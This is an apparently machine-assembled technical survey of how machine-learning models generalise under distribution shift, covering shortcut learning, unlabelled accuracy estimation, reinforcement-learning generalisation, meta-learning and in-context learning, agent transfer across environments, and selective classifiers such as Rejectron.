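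Adapting a model after deployment can bring the problem back. In *test-time adaptation*, a system adjusts some of its parameters using unlabelled deployment inputs, usually to reduce the *entropy* of its predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of one such method on blurred ImageNet pictures, differing only in the seed. Final entropy was almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate, so low entropy could not identify the best run. Training several adapted copies to differ from one another and combining their predictions improved accuracy by a few percentage points.

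Validation data that contain a shortcut can help in choosing between models if the shortcut is labelled correctly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts. On a dataset of follicle images, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably in the final test, and some did worse than the uncorrected model, but the model with the highest validation score still did best. When an automatic tool supplied the shortcut labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

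### When better models do worse

When a learning problem is underspecified, test accuracy gives little information about deployment accuracy, and a model that does better in testing can do worse in deployment. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training and test pictures, but the backgrounds are swapped in deployment. A model that relies more on the background will then do better in testing and worse in deployment.

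An earlier large study had looked for such inverse patterns and found none, but Teney and colleagues found them in the same Camelyon17 data. They took ten networks that differed only in their seed and retrained the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, accuracy at the familiar hospitals and at the new one moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The pattern became much clearer when they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features.

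The pattern disappeared when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical band, as in the earlier study. Researchers usually compare architectures to get variety, but different architectures often learn similar things. Four of five further datasets showed inverse patterns to some extent. In such cases, choosing the model with the best ordinary test score, as many benchmarks recommend, would miss the best models for deployment.

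Wrong labels in the training data are one reason why higher accuracy before a shift can go with lower accuracy after it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and added random errors to the labels. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher test accuracy before the shift tended to have lower accuracy after it. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors.

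A network can memorise a wrong label only by using something peculiar to that example, because the relevant features indicate a different answer. Each memorised error can therefore leave some weight on irrelevant features. These weights do little harm while the irrelevant features keep their usual values, but a shift can change many of those values at once.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer "yes" if the score is positive. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to each of $k$ irrelevant features. The shift lowers each of these features by 0.5 on average, with independent normal variation of standard deviation 1, and no score before the shift is above 10. If $k$ is more than 20, the probability that the shift turns a given "yes" into "no" is at least

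$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(0.5-10/k)^2}{2}\right)$$

This is 12% for 25 irrelevant features, 89% for 50, and more than 99.9% for 100. The average push grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, so the push exceeds the variation when $k$ is large enough.

In the linear experiments, more training data always raised accuracy when there was no shift, but with noisy labels it lowered accuracy after the shift. If 5% of labels are wrong, a dataset ten times as large contains ten times as many errors to memorise.

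### Failures hidden in an average

Shortcuts do surprisingly little harm on most benchmarks, given how common they are. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the benchmarks themselves. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading datasets still show that relationship, so they cannot test whether a method removes shortcuts. The researchers criticise what the datasets contain, but do not claim that anyone chose them to produce this result.

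The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Test images from another hospital would not expose this reliance if treated patients there had tubes too. But the patients who most need the model have not been diagnosed yet, so they have no tube.

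A benchmark's average can also hide a harmful shift within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which better models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, records which models classify each example correctly, then looks for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlates most negatively with ordinary accuracy. They found the subsets using one group of models and checked them on other models.

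For 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). For wildlife pictures from a new camera, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about a sixth of the pictures. The method found much smaller subsets in some other datasets, including only 6% of a collection of sketches. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the subsets the method found are not just collections of hard pictures.

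A strong negative correlation does not imply a large loss, because it measures how consistently two quantities move in opposite directions, not how far. Suppose a weaker model is 80% accurate on three quarters of the images and 50% accurate on the rest, while a better model is 78% and 70% accurate on the same groups. Overall accuracy rises from 72.5% to 76%, and the larger group loses only two points. Choosing the subset for its negative correlation also exaggerates the effect, and checking it on other models does not show that new X-rays would follow the same pattern. The subsets' recognisable content is more useful, because a hospital can check for it. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area.

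Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the line "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the published version they wrote that it "can be". The evidence supports only the weaker claim. How often accuracy follows a line depends on which shifts we count, and the benchmarks are not a random sample of the shifts that deployed systems meet. Replacing them with datasets chosen for their harmful shortcuts would test robustness better, but it would not improve estimates of how often deployment goes wrong.

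### Estimating accuracy without labels

A deployed system usually has plenty of inputs and few correct answers. Several methods try to estimate its accuracy from the inputs alone.

One method estimates accuracy in deployment from the model's confidence. It uses labelled validation data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. The estimate is the share of deployment predictions above the same threshold. Another method compares models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two networks give the same answer also follows a line, and that the two lines are nearly the same. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line.

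*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the correct order of accuracy and −1 if the method reverses that order. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its correlation there was above 0.7.

| Dataset | Shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
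|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Worst-served group of X-ray patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

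The methods work well on artificial damage, which most earlier studies used to test them. On the tissue images, anyone who chose a model by agreement would probably have chosen a bad one.

Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts make models confidently wrong. In a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Networks that share a shortcut may also agree on the same wrong answers. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues divided another dataset by object type, which creates groups without a strong shortcut, and the methods did not fail there.

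No method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled deployment data can work for every shift. In the papaya shop example, either all the fruit is tasty or none is, and the unlabelled papayas are the same in both cases. A classifier that always answers "not tasty" has an accuracy of 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the method would have to give the same estimate for both. A modest number of labels from deployment would be enough to tell the cases apart.

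### Whether broad training makes deployment familiar

Another approach is to train on so much varied data that little in deployment is new. The first results were mixed. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet left models on the same line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but moved them to a different line for the wildlife cameras. On the tissue images, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread in accuracy at that hospital but did not eliminate it.

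Models trained on pictures from across the web do much better after many shifts than earlier networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP, for example, did well on drawings of objects that the earlier networks recognised only in photographs. But its training data include many drawings, so the test may have been in-distribution for CLIP, though it was out-of-distribution for the earlier networks.

In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell but remained high, so near-copies could not explain most of its success. In 2024 they removed whole styles. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and paintings than models also trained on such pictures, so much of CLIP's success with drawings depended on having drawings in its training data. Developers therefore have to consider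 whether their training data covers the relevant kinds of input, which requires knowing which kinds matter.

Researchers can fully control what a language model's training covers only by training a small model from scratch. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues did this with puzzles about strings of letters, where the model had to apply operations such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the string, and write out its steps. The models solved the kinds of puzzle they had trained on, but mostly failed when familiar operations came in new combinations or when strings were longer or shorter than before. A little training on the new cases fixed many of these failures. Such small models are weak evidence about large ones, which have been trained on many ways of combining steps. The same test is hard to run on a large model because nobody can list everything it was trained on.

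### New proofs and easy questions

Unproved theorems avoid this difficulty because no training set can contain their proofs. In 2026 AI models proved theorems that had been open for decades or longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking program Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The original version of the hypothesis dates from 1859.

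The models cannot have recalled these proofs, so they must have generalised beyond the finished arguments in their training data. It is less clear how far they generalised, because the training data contain more than a century of partial results and techniques, and a proof can be new even if each step resembles something familiar. Mathematics also has an advantage over most kinds of deployment, because a proof checker rejects wrong attempts and one success is enough, however many failures came before it. A new proof therefore shows that a model can solve a problem, but not how often it would succeed if it tried again.

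Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently models answer easy questions, using an exam of 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several chances, each of the five could still solve at least one question in every group.

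Part of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so the lower figure can occur even if the variants are no harder for the models than the original questions. It still shows that a correct answer to one question is an imperfect guide to the next, even when the two are almost the same.

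The exam also overrepresents easy tasks that models were known to get wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. This suggests that many failures came from misreading the picture rather than from an unfamiliar kind of problem. The results don't fully separate these two causes, because nobody knows how many similar pictures were in the training data. The 85.8% figure also doesn't estimate how reliable the models will be in use, because that depends on how often people ask questions like these.

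## Agents trained on a sample of environments

Agents can generalise badly even when the new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, because an agent that misinterprets its surroundings has to continue from wherever the mistake leaves it and may repeat the mistake at every step. A classifier that mislabels a picture, by contrast, gets only that answer wrong.

### Map reading and peeking

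*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters. Every zoo has a hand-drawn map that shows the otters' enclosure unambiguously. The robot can read the map or peek through the windows, a method that works 95% of the time in any zoo.

During training, the robot visits the same few zoos until it reads their maps perfectly. Map reading then succeeds every time and peeking only 95% of the time, so standard reinforcement learning trains the robot to read maps. In a new zoo the map is unfamiliar, and if the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly, it fails four times as often as it would by peeking. Peeking is then the better policy, even though it was not the best one in any training zoo. If the robot had trained in enough zoos, it would read more than 95% of new maps correctly, and map reading would be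 the right choice.

A classifier doesn't face this problem, because it has to give some label, and the most probable label is the best answer whether its probability is 99% or 40%. The robot has an alternative to map reading, and whether it should use it depends on how often it misreads new maps. It can't learn this from its training rewards, because it never misreads the training maps.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea by turning image classification into a task for an agent. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has guessed 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of guesses. Two variants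 did as well as this agent in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order from most to least probable.

Suppose a picture is a shirt with probability 0.7, a coat with 0.2 and a dress with 0.1. An agent that always answers "shirt" makes 20 wrong guesses when the picture is not a shirt, for an average of $0.3\times20=6$. Trying the labels from most to least likely reduces the average to $0.2\times1+0.1\times2=0.4$. An agent without memory cannot follow this order because it has no record of what it has tried. Its best policy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an average of about 1.6 wrong guesses.

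### The epistemic POMDP

In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the environment's state. The zoo is fully observable in the usual sense, since the map shows where the otters are. But a robot that cannot reliably read the map is in much the same position as one whose map has a piece missing. Ghosh and colleagues define the *epistemic POMDP* to make this precise ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"):

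1. Start with a prior $P(M)$ over environments. Each $M$ is a complete environment with all its contexts, such as every possible zoo together with its map.
2. Let $D$ be the evidence available from the training contexts. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, $P(M\mid D)$. The environments that remain probable agree about the training zoos but may disagree about how to read other maps.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one $M$ from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends. The agent sees the state within $M$, but not which $M$ it is in.

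Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. If the true environment really came from the prior, the expected return in deployment is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

This is also the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, so the policy that does best there has the highest expected return in deployment. The result depends on the prior in step 1. If that prior gave most of its weight to environments with easily readable maps, the best policy under it would be to read the map, and the robot would fail if the real maps were hard to read.

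The best policy usually needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which $M$ the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why recurrent networks improved generalisation in earlier robotics work. The world-model theorems start from an agent that already copes with change, whereas this construction gives the best response to limited evidence.

A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment consistent with the evidence and still be a bad choice. For example, suppose a button earns 1 point per press in environment A and loses 200 in environment B, and the posterior probability of A is 99%. Always pressing the button is optimal with 99% probability, but it averages $0.99-2=-1.01$ points per step. Tossing a coin to decide whether to press it loses half as much on average.

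When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best action may be one that isn't optimal in any of the possible environments. Suppose environments A and B are equally probable, and the agent has two buttons. One button earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, and the other does the reverse. An agent without memory should press neither, because each loses half a point on average, even though one button is the best choice in A and the other is the best choice in B.

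Training methods often reward some randomness in an agent's actions, which can help an agent that would otherwise repeat its mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such general-purpose randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on what the agent is uncertain about. For example, an agent should take the route it has learned in a maze like those in training, but it may do better to move more randomly in an unfamiliar one.

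### An ensemble in place of a posterior

Nobody can write down a realistic prior over video games or compute the posterior, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated the posterior with an ensemble of four policies. Their method, LEEP, trains each policy on its own random resample of the training levels, in which some levels appear several times and others not at all. It combines the four policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. Each policy learns to score well on its resample, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.

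At a junction where all four policies turn left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does the same. If two turn left with probability 0.9 and the other two turn right with probability 0.9, the combined policy turns each way half the time. It therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree, so an agent that took the wrong turn will probably try the other one later.

LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which agents were known to do much worse on new levels than on training levels. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard method, in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started with, a decline that LEEP avoided. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty for disagreement also improved on PPO, but by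 less.

Resampling only partly replaces a prior, and Ghosh and colleagues call their method a crude approximation. It shows how much a policy depends on which of the 200 levels it saw, but it cannot introduce anything that those levels lack. If the exit were in the top right corner of every training maze, all four policies could learn to go there, and they would agree just as closely in a maze with the exit elsewhere. Each policy's behaviour on unfamiliar levels also depends on the network's implicit prior.

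These results date from 2021 and concern new levels of a familiar game. Developers of more recent game-playing agents, such as SIMA 2 and NitroGen, train them on many games and test them on unseen ones, as Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*.

*Domain randomisation* broadens the training sample. Engineers randomly vary a simulator's settings, such as friction or surface texture, so that the policy works under many of them. A walking robot cannot see the friction, so it has to find a gait that suits the whole range or infer the friction from its first steps. This makes the training environment partly hidden too, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest may be why the method works. The範囲 of friction values that the engineers choose is a prior over floors. Other methods choose the training environments adversarially, to protect against the worst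 case.

### How a training sampler becomes a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain exactly how this happens in *memory-based meta-learning*, which trains a network with a memory on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. For prediction tasks, training repeats four steps:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a task $i$ at random, with probability $w_i$.
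3. Generate a sequence from that task, and have the network predict each symbol from the earlier ones.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its log loss.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through its memory.

The network never receives the task's identity. Its expected loss therefore depends only on how often each sequence $x$ occurs overall, which is the Bayesian mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, with tasks in place of candidate environments. If the network gives $x$ the probability $q(x)$, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

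$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\ln q(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\ln \xi(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;0$$

The difference is zero only when $q=\xi$. A perfectly trained network therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learner whose prior weights are the sampling probabilities $w_i$ chosen by the sampler's designer, though nobody programmed the network to apply Bayes' rule.

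Ortega and colleagues give the example of continuing the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people would answer 5, but the polynomial $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$ also fits and gives 29. A meta-trained network would assign 29 a higher probability than 5 if its training sampler had produced that polynomial more often than counting. Similarly, the optimal policy for an agent that acts is the one with the highest expected return under the sampler's distribution, and it includes the right amount of exploration for that distribution.

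In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether real networks reach this optimum, using 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payoffs. Recurrent networks trained on 20-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions in all 14.

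The team also compared the internal states of the two kinds of agent. The Bayesian coin predictor only needs to count heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. The networks seemed to keep some information about the order of the flips, but a simple mapping from their states to the Bayesian ones preserved nearly all of their predictions.

This is good evidence for the theory on small problems. Mikulik and colleagues stress that the theory applies only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it, and that either condition may fail on more complex tasks.

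### A coin from outside the training range

The sampler's influence is easiest to see when deployment differs from training. Consider three predictors that have each reached the optimum for a different sampler of coins. The first sampler draws biases from a bell-shaped distribution, Beta(50, 50), with about 95% of coins between 0.4 and 0.6. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the optimal probability of heads is

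$$\frac{50+h}{100+n}$$

One predictor behaves as if it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. Another is trained on coins whose biases are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which gives Laplace's rule: after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The third is trained on coins whose biases are drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6. All three are then tested on a coin that lands heads 95% of the time.

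| Tosses seen | Heads | Bell curve around 0.5 | All biases equally likely | Only 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.575 | 0.909 | 0.570 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.725 | 0.941 | 0.593 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.599 |

After 20 tosses, the predictors in the third and last columns look almost the same. The bell curve gives a little weight to extreme coins, so its predictor eventually learns, although it needs 800 tosses to reach 0.90. The predictor trained only on biases from 0.4 to 0.6 can never go above 0.6, so it keeps losing about half a bit per toss compared with a predictor given the coin's bias.

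The table shows the optimal predictions, but a real network may not match them here. With the bell-shaped sampler, only about one in 14,000 training sequences of 20 tosses contains 19 or more heads. Errors on such sequences hardly affect the training loss, so the network's predictions for them may depend mostly on its architecture and training method. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about inputs that never occurred in training, and list generalisation outside the training distribution as an open problem. The sampler's prior therefore describes the network most reliably on sequences that are common in training, where the prior has the least effect on the optimal predictions.

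### In-context learning

Language models adapt in a similar way through *in-context learning*, picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the largest language models as implicitly meta-trained, because text comes from a huge variety of sources and the model has to infer from context what kind of text it is continuing. The prior here is the mixture of sources in the training text, which nobody can write down.

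On this view, a prompt is evidence that can change the weights of tasks already in the prior but cannot add a new one. Genewein and colleagues tested this with networks trained on coins of every bias. In theory, a prompt of 200 tosses with 40 heads is enough to adapt such a network to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The prompt moves the predicted probability of heads to 20.3%, and later tosses hardly change it.

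They also tried to adapt the networks to a mixture in which half the sequences came from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin. Both coins were within the training range, but no prompt they tried gave optimal predictions. A longer prompt concentrates the predictor's probability on a single bias, but this mixture requires it to put probability on two. Even prompts made of arbitrary numbers instead of real tokens failed, though adjusting the networks' weights could succeed.

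Genewein and colleagues caution that this theory cannot explain everything that large models do in context. It is also hard to tell whether a task is new to such a model, because its training distribution is unknown and it may be able to combine familiar skills.

Small models trained from scratch can be checked more closely. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with the exact Bayesian predictor for their training tasks. The gap generally shrank as the number of training prompts rose from 500 to 2,000 and as the prompts grew longer.

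How a network generalises also depends on how many different tasks it was trained on. A network trained on just three coins, with biases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, can minimise its training loss by working out which of the three it has. If it is then given a coin with a bias of 0.55, its predictions will move towards one of those three biases. Training on thousands of different coins makes estimating the bias itself a better strategy. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues studied this change in *linear regression*, where the model must infer from examples how each input contributes to a numerical output. With few training tasks, the best predictor for the training data treats those tasks as the only possible ones. As the number of tasks grows, a trained model comes closer to the best predictor for the whole distribution they came from. This took thousands of tasks in their experiments, which used prompts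 of 16 or 64 examples, but later work found that the number varies greatly with the set-up.

### Rare tasks in the training mixture

Training on more tasks from the same distribution does not necessarily prepare a model for tasks far from the distribution's centre. Azizian and Hasan (2026, first released October 2025) studied the effect of the distribution's shape in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme tasks are rare but not vanishingly rare.

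They prove that after $T$ examples in the prompt, the ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty about the true task $\theta^*$ is at most roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\theta^*)}$$

plus terms that depend little on the prior. Here $w(\theta^*)$ is the density that the training distribution gives to the task. The same logarithm limited the total loss of the universal mixture.

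When each task is described by a single number, a normal distribution can be compared with a heavier-tailed one of the same variance, such as a Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom. For a task 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, the negative log density is 2.0 under the normal distribution and 2.8 under the Student's $t$. At six standard deviations, it is 18.9 under the normal distribution and 7.7 under the Student's $t$. Heavy tails therefore increase the negative log density a little at moderate distances and reduce it a lot at extreme ones.

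Among transformers trained on linear regression with an unlimited supply of tasks, those trained on task distributions with lighter tails had the lowest error when the test tasks were close to the training distribution, and those trained on heavier tails did best when the test tasks were far from it. Heavy tails also make it harder to learn from a limited sample, because a few extreme tasks can dominate the average. When Azizian and Hasan trained on a small number of tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

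Sequences in which the distant past influences the present also needed more training tasks. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error in one such process but barely changed it in a process with weaker links to the past.

All of these were controlled numerical tasks. Azizian and Hasan expect their conclusions to apply directly to models for tabular data, whose developers often choose the training distribution themselves. For text, they suggest that a mixture with many rare kinds of task might help in-context learning. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

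### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer between environments with different rules. They used Qwen2.5 language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained each by reinforcement learning in one environment, and tested it in five:

- WebShop, an online shop;
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine;
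- TextCraft, which involves crafting items from the game Minecraft;
- ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text;
- BabyAI, a simple grid world.

The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
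| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

Training in one environment raised the score by an average of 41 points in that environment and 3.4 points in the others. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 combinations with different training and test environments and fell in the other five. Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was much stronger. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

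The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. Training in SearchQA taught it to search for the important details and pick out the relevant results, which is useful in both environments.

The largest loss came after training in BabyAI, when the agent's score in WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. After examining the agent's behaviour, Xi and colleagues conclude that it came to depend on this list and often failed to produce valid actions without it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training almost doubled the smaller model's score in WebShop, from 15.30 to 28.36. The smaller model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.19 to 4.50.

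Agents trained in several environments one after another did well in those environments. When the larger model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it reached 82.50 in TextCraft and lost only 0.18 points in WebShop. Training in all five environments in sequence gave results similar to training on a mix of them. However, training in an additional environment did not always improve scores in environments the agent had not trained in. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.30 in WebShop, but its WebShop score fell to 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

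Both models are small by current standards, and large models have usually trained on far more varied data, so their gains and losses may differ in size. The experiment still shows that reinforcement learning can make an agent much better in one environment and worse in another, and that a developer may not be able to predict which from the training scores.

### The case for more environments

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should respond by greatly increasing the number of training environments. They distinguish this from two easier steps, recording more attempts at the same tasks and adding new tasks under the same rules, such as more items to buy in the same online shop. A new environment, in their sense, changes the rules that set which actions are available, what they do, what the agent observes or what feedback it gets. The agent must also be able to detect the change, so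 rewriting a shop's code without changing how it responds to the agent's actions would not count.

Programs can generate environments in bulk from explicit rules, which makes it easy to check the feedback and to change one component at a time, but the results may be too simple. Learned *world models*, which simulate an environment from a description, can cover much more variety, but it is harder to make sure their rules are consistent.

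The argument comes with no experiments, and Xi and colleagues' results only partly support it. They found weak transfer between environments with different rules, the problem Zhang and colleagues want to solve. But the damage from adding BabyAI suggests that the choice of environments matters as well as their number. If every generated environment listed the available actions, agents could learn to depend on that list however many environments they trained on.

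Zhang and colleagues also discuss several objections. A few carefully built environments may be more useful than many poor ones. Agents trained in synthetic environments may learn quirks of the generator that don't exist in real software. And an agent that will only ever work in one online shop may not need to adapt to new rules. Zhang and colleagues largely accept this last objection, but suggest that even then developers could train the agent on controlled variations of the shop, so that it doesn't fail when the layout changes.

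## Guarantees for learners that may abstain

Training in more environments leaves fewer surprises for deployment, but some will remain. A system that recognises them can decline to act, as when a classifier passes a case to a person or a self-driving car pulls over. Theorists can also prove stronger guarantees for learners that have this option. A learner that may refuse some inputs can keep its errors rare however much the inputs change, whereas one that must answer every input can be wrong about most deployment cases.

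A *selective classifier* is a hypothesis $h$ together with a set $G$ of inputs that it answers. It refuses everything outside $G$. Refusing every input would avoid all errors, so a useful guarantee must limit both errors and refusals.

### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed a guarantee of this kind, *PQ learning*. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. The true labelling rule $f$ belongs to a known class and is the same in training and deployment. For every such $f$ and every $P$ and $Q$, the learner must find an $h$ and a $G$ that satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

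$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[x\in G\text{ and }h(x)\neq f(x)\big]\;+\;\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin G\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The first term is the share of deployment inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, and the second is the share of inputs from the training distribution that it refuses to answer. The second term uses the training distribution because no learner could limit refusals under every $Q$, since $Q$ might contain only inputs whose labels the training data do not determine.

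The learner needs unlabelled deployment inputs because most classifiers misclassify a few rare inputs, and the deployment data could consist entirely of near-copies of one such input. For example, a spammer who finds one image that gets past a filter can send it thousands of times. A dense cluster of copies in the deployment sample looks unusual even if each copy looks ordinary on its own.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

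1. Fit $h$ to the training examples by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and start by answering every input.
2. Search the class for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the answered deployment inputs as possible.
3. If $c$ and $h$ disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the deployment sample, refuse all inputs on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

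The search in step 2 can reuse ERM. With $n$ deployment inputs, we run it on a dataset that contains each training example $n+1$ times with the label from $h$, and each answered deployment input once with the opposite label. A single training error then counts for more than errors on all the deployment inputs combined, so the best-fitting rule is the $c$ we want.

When the algorithm stops, errors are rare, because the true rule $f$ is always a candidate in step 2. If $h$ were wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the deployment sample, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on those inputs and the search would continue. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to identify $f$. It also never refuses a training example, since every $c$ agrees with $h$ on all of them. By a VC argument, it will then rarely refuse fresh inputs from $P$.

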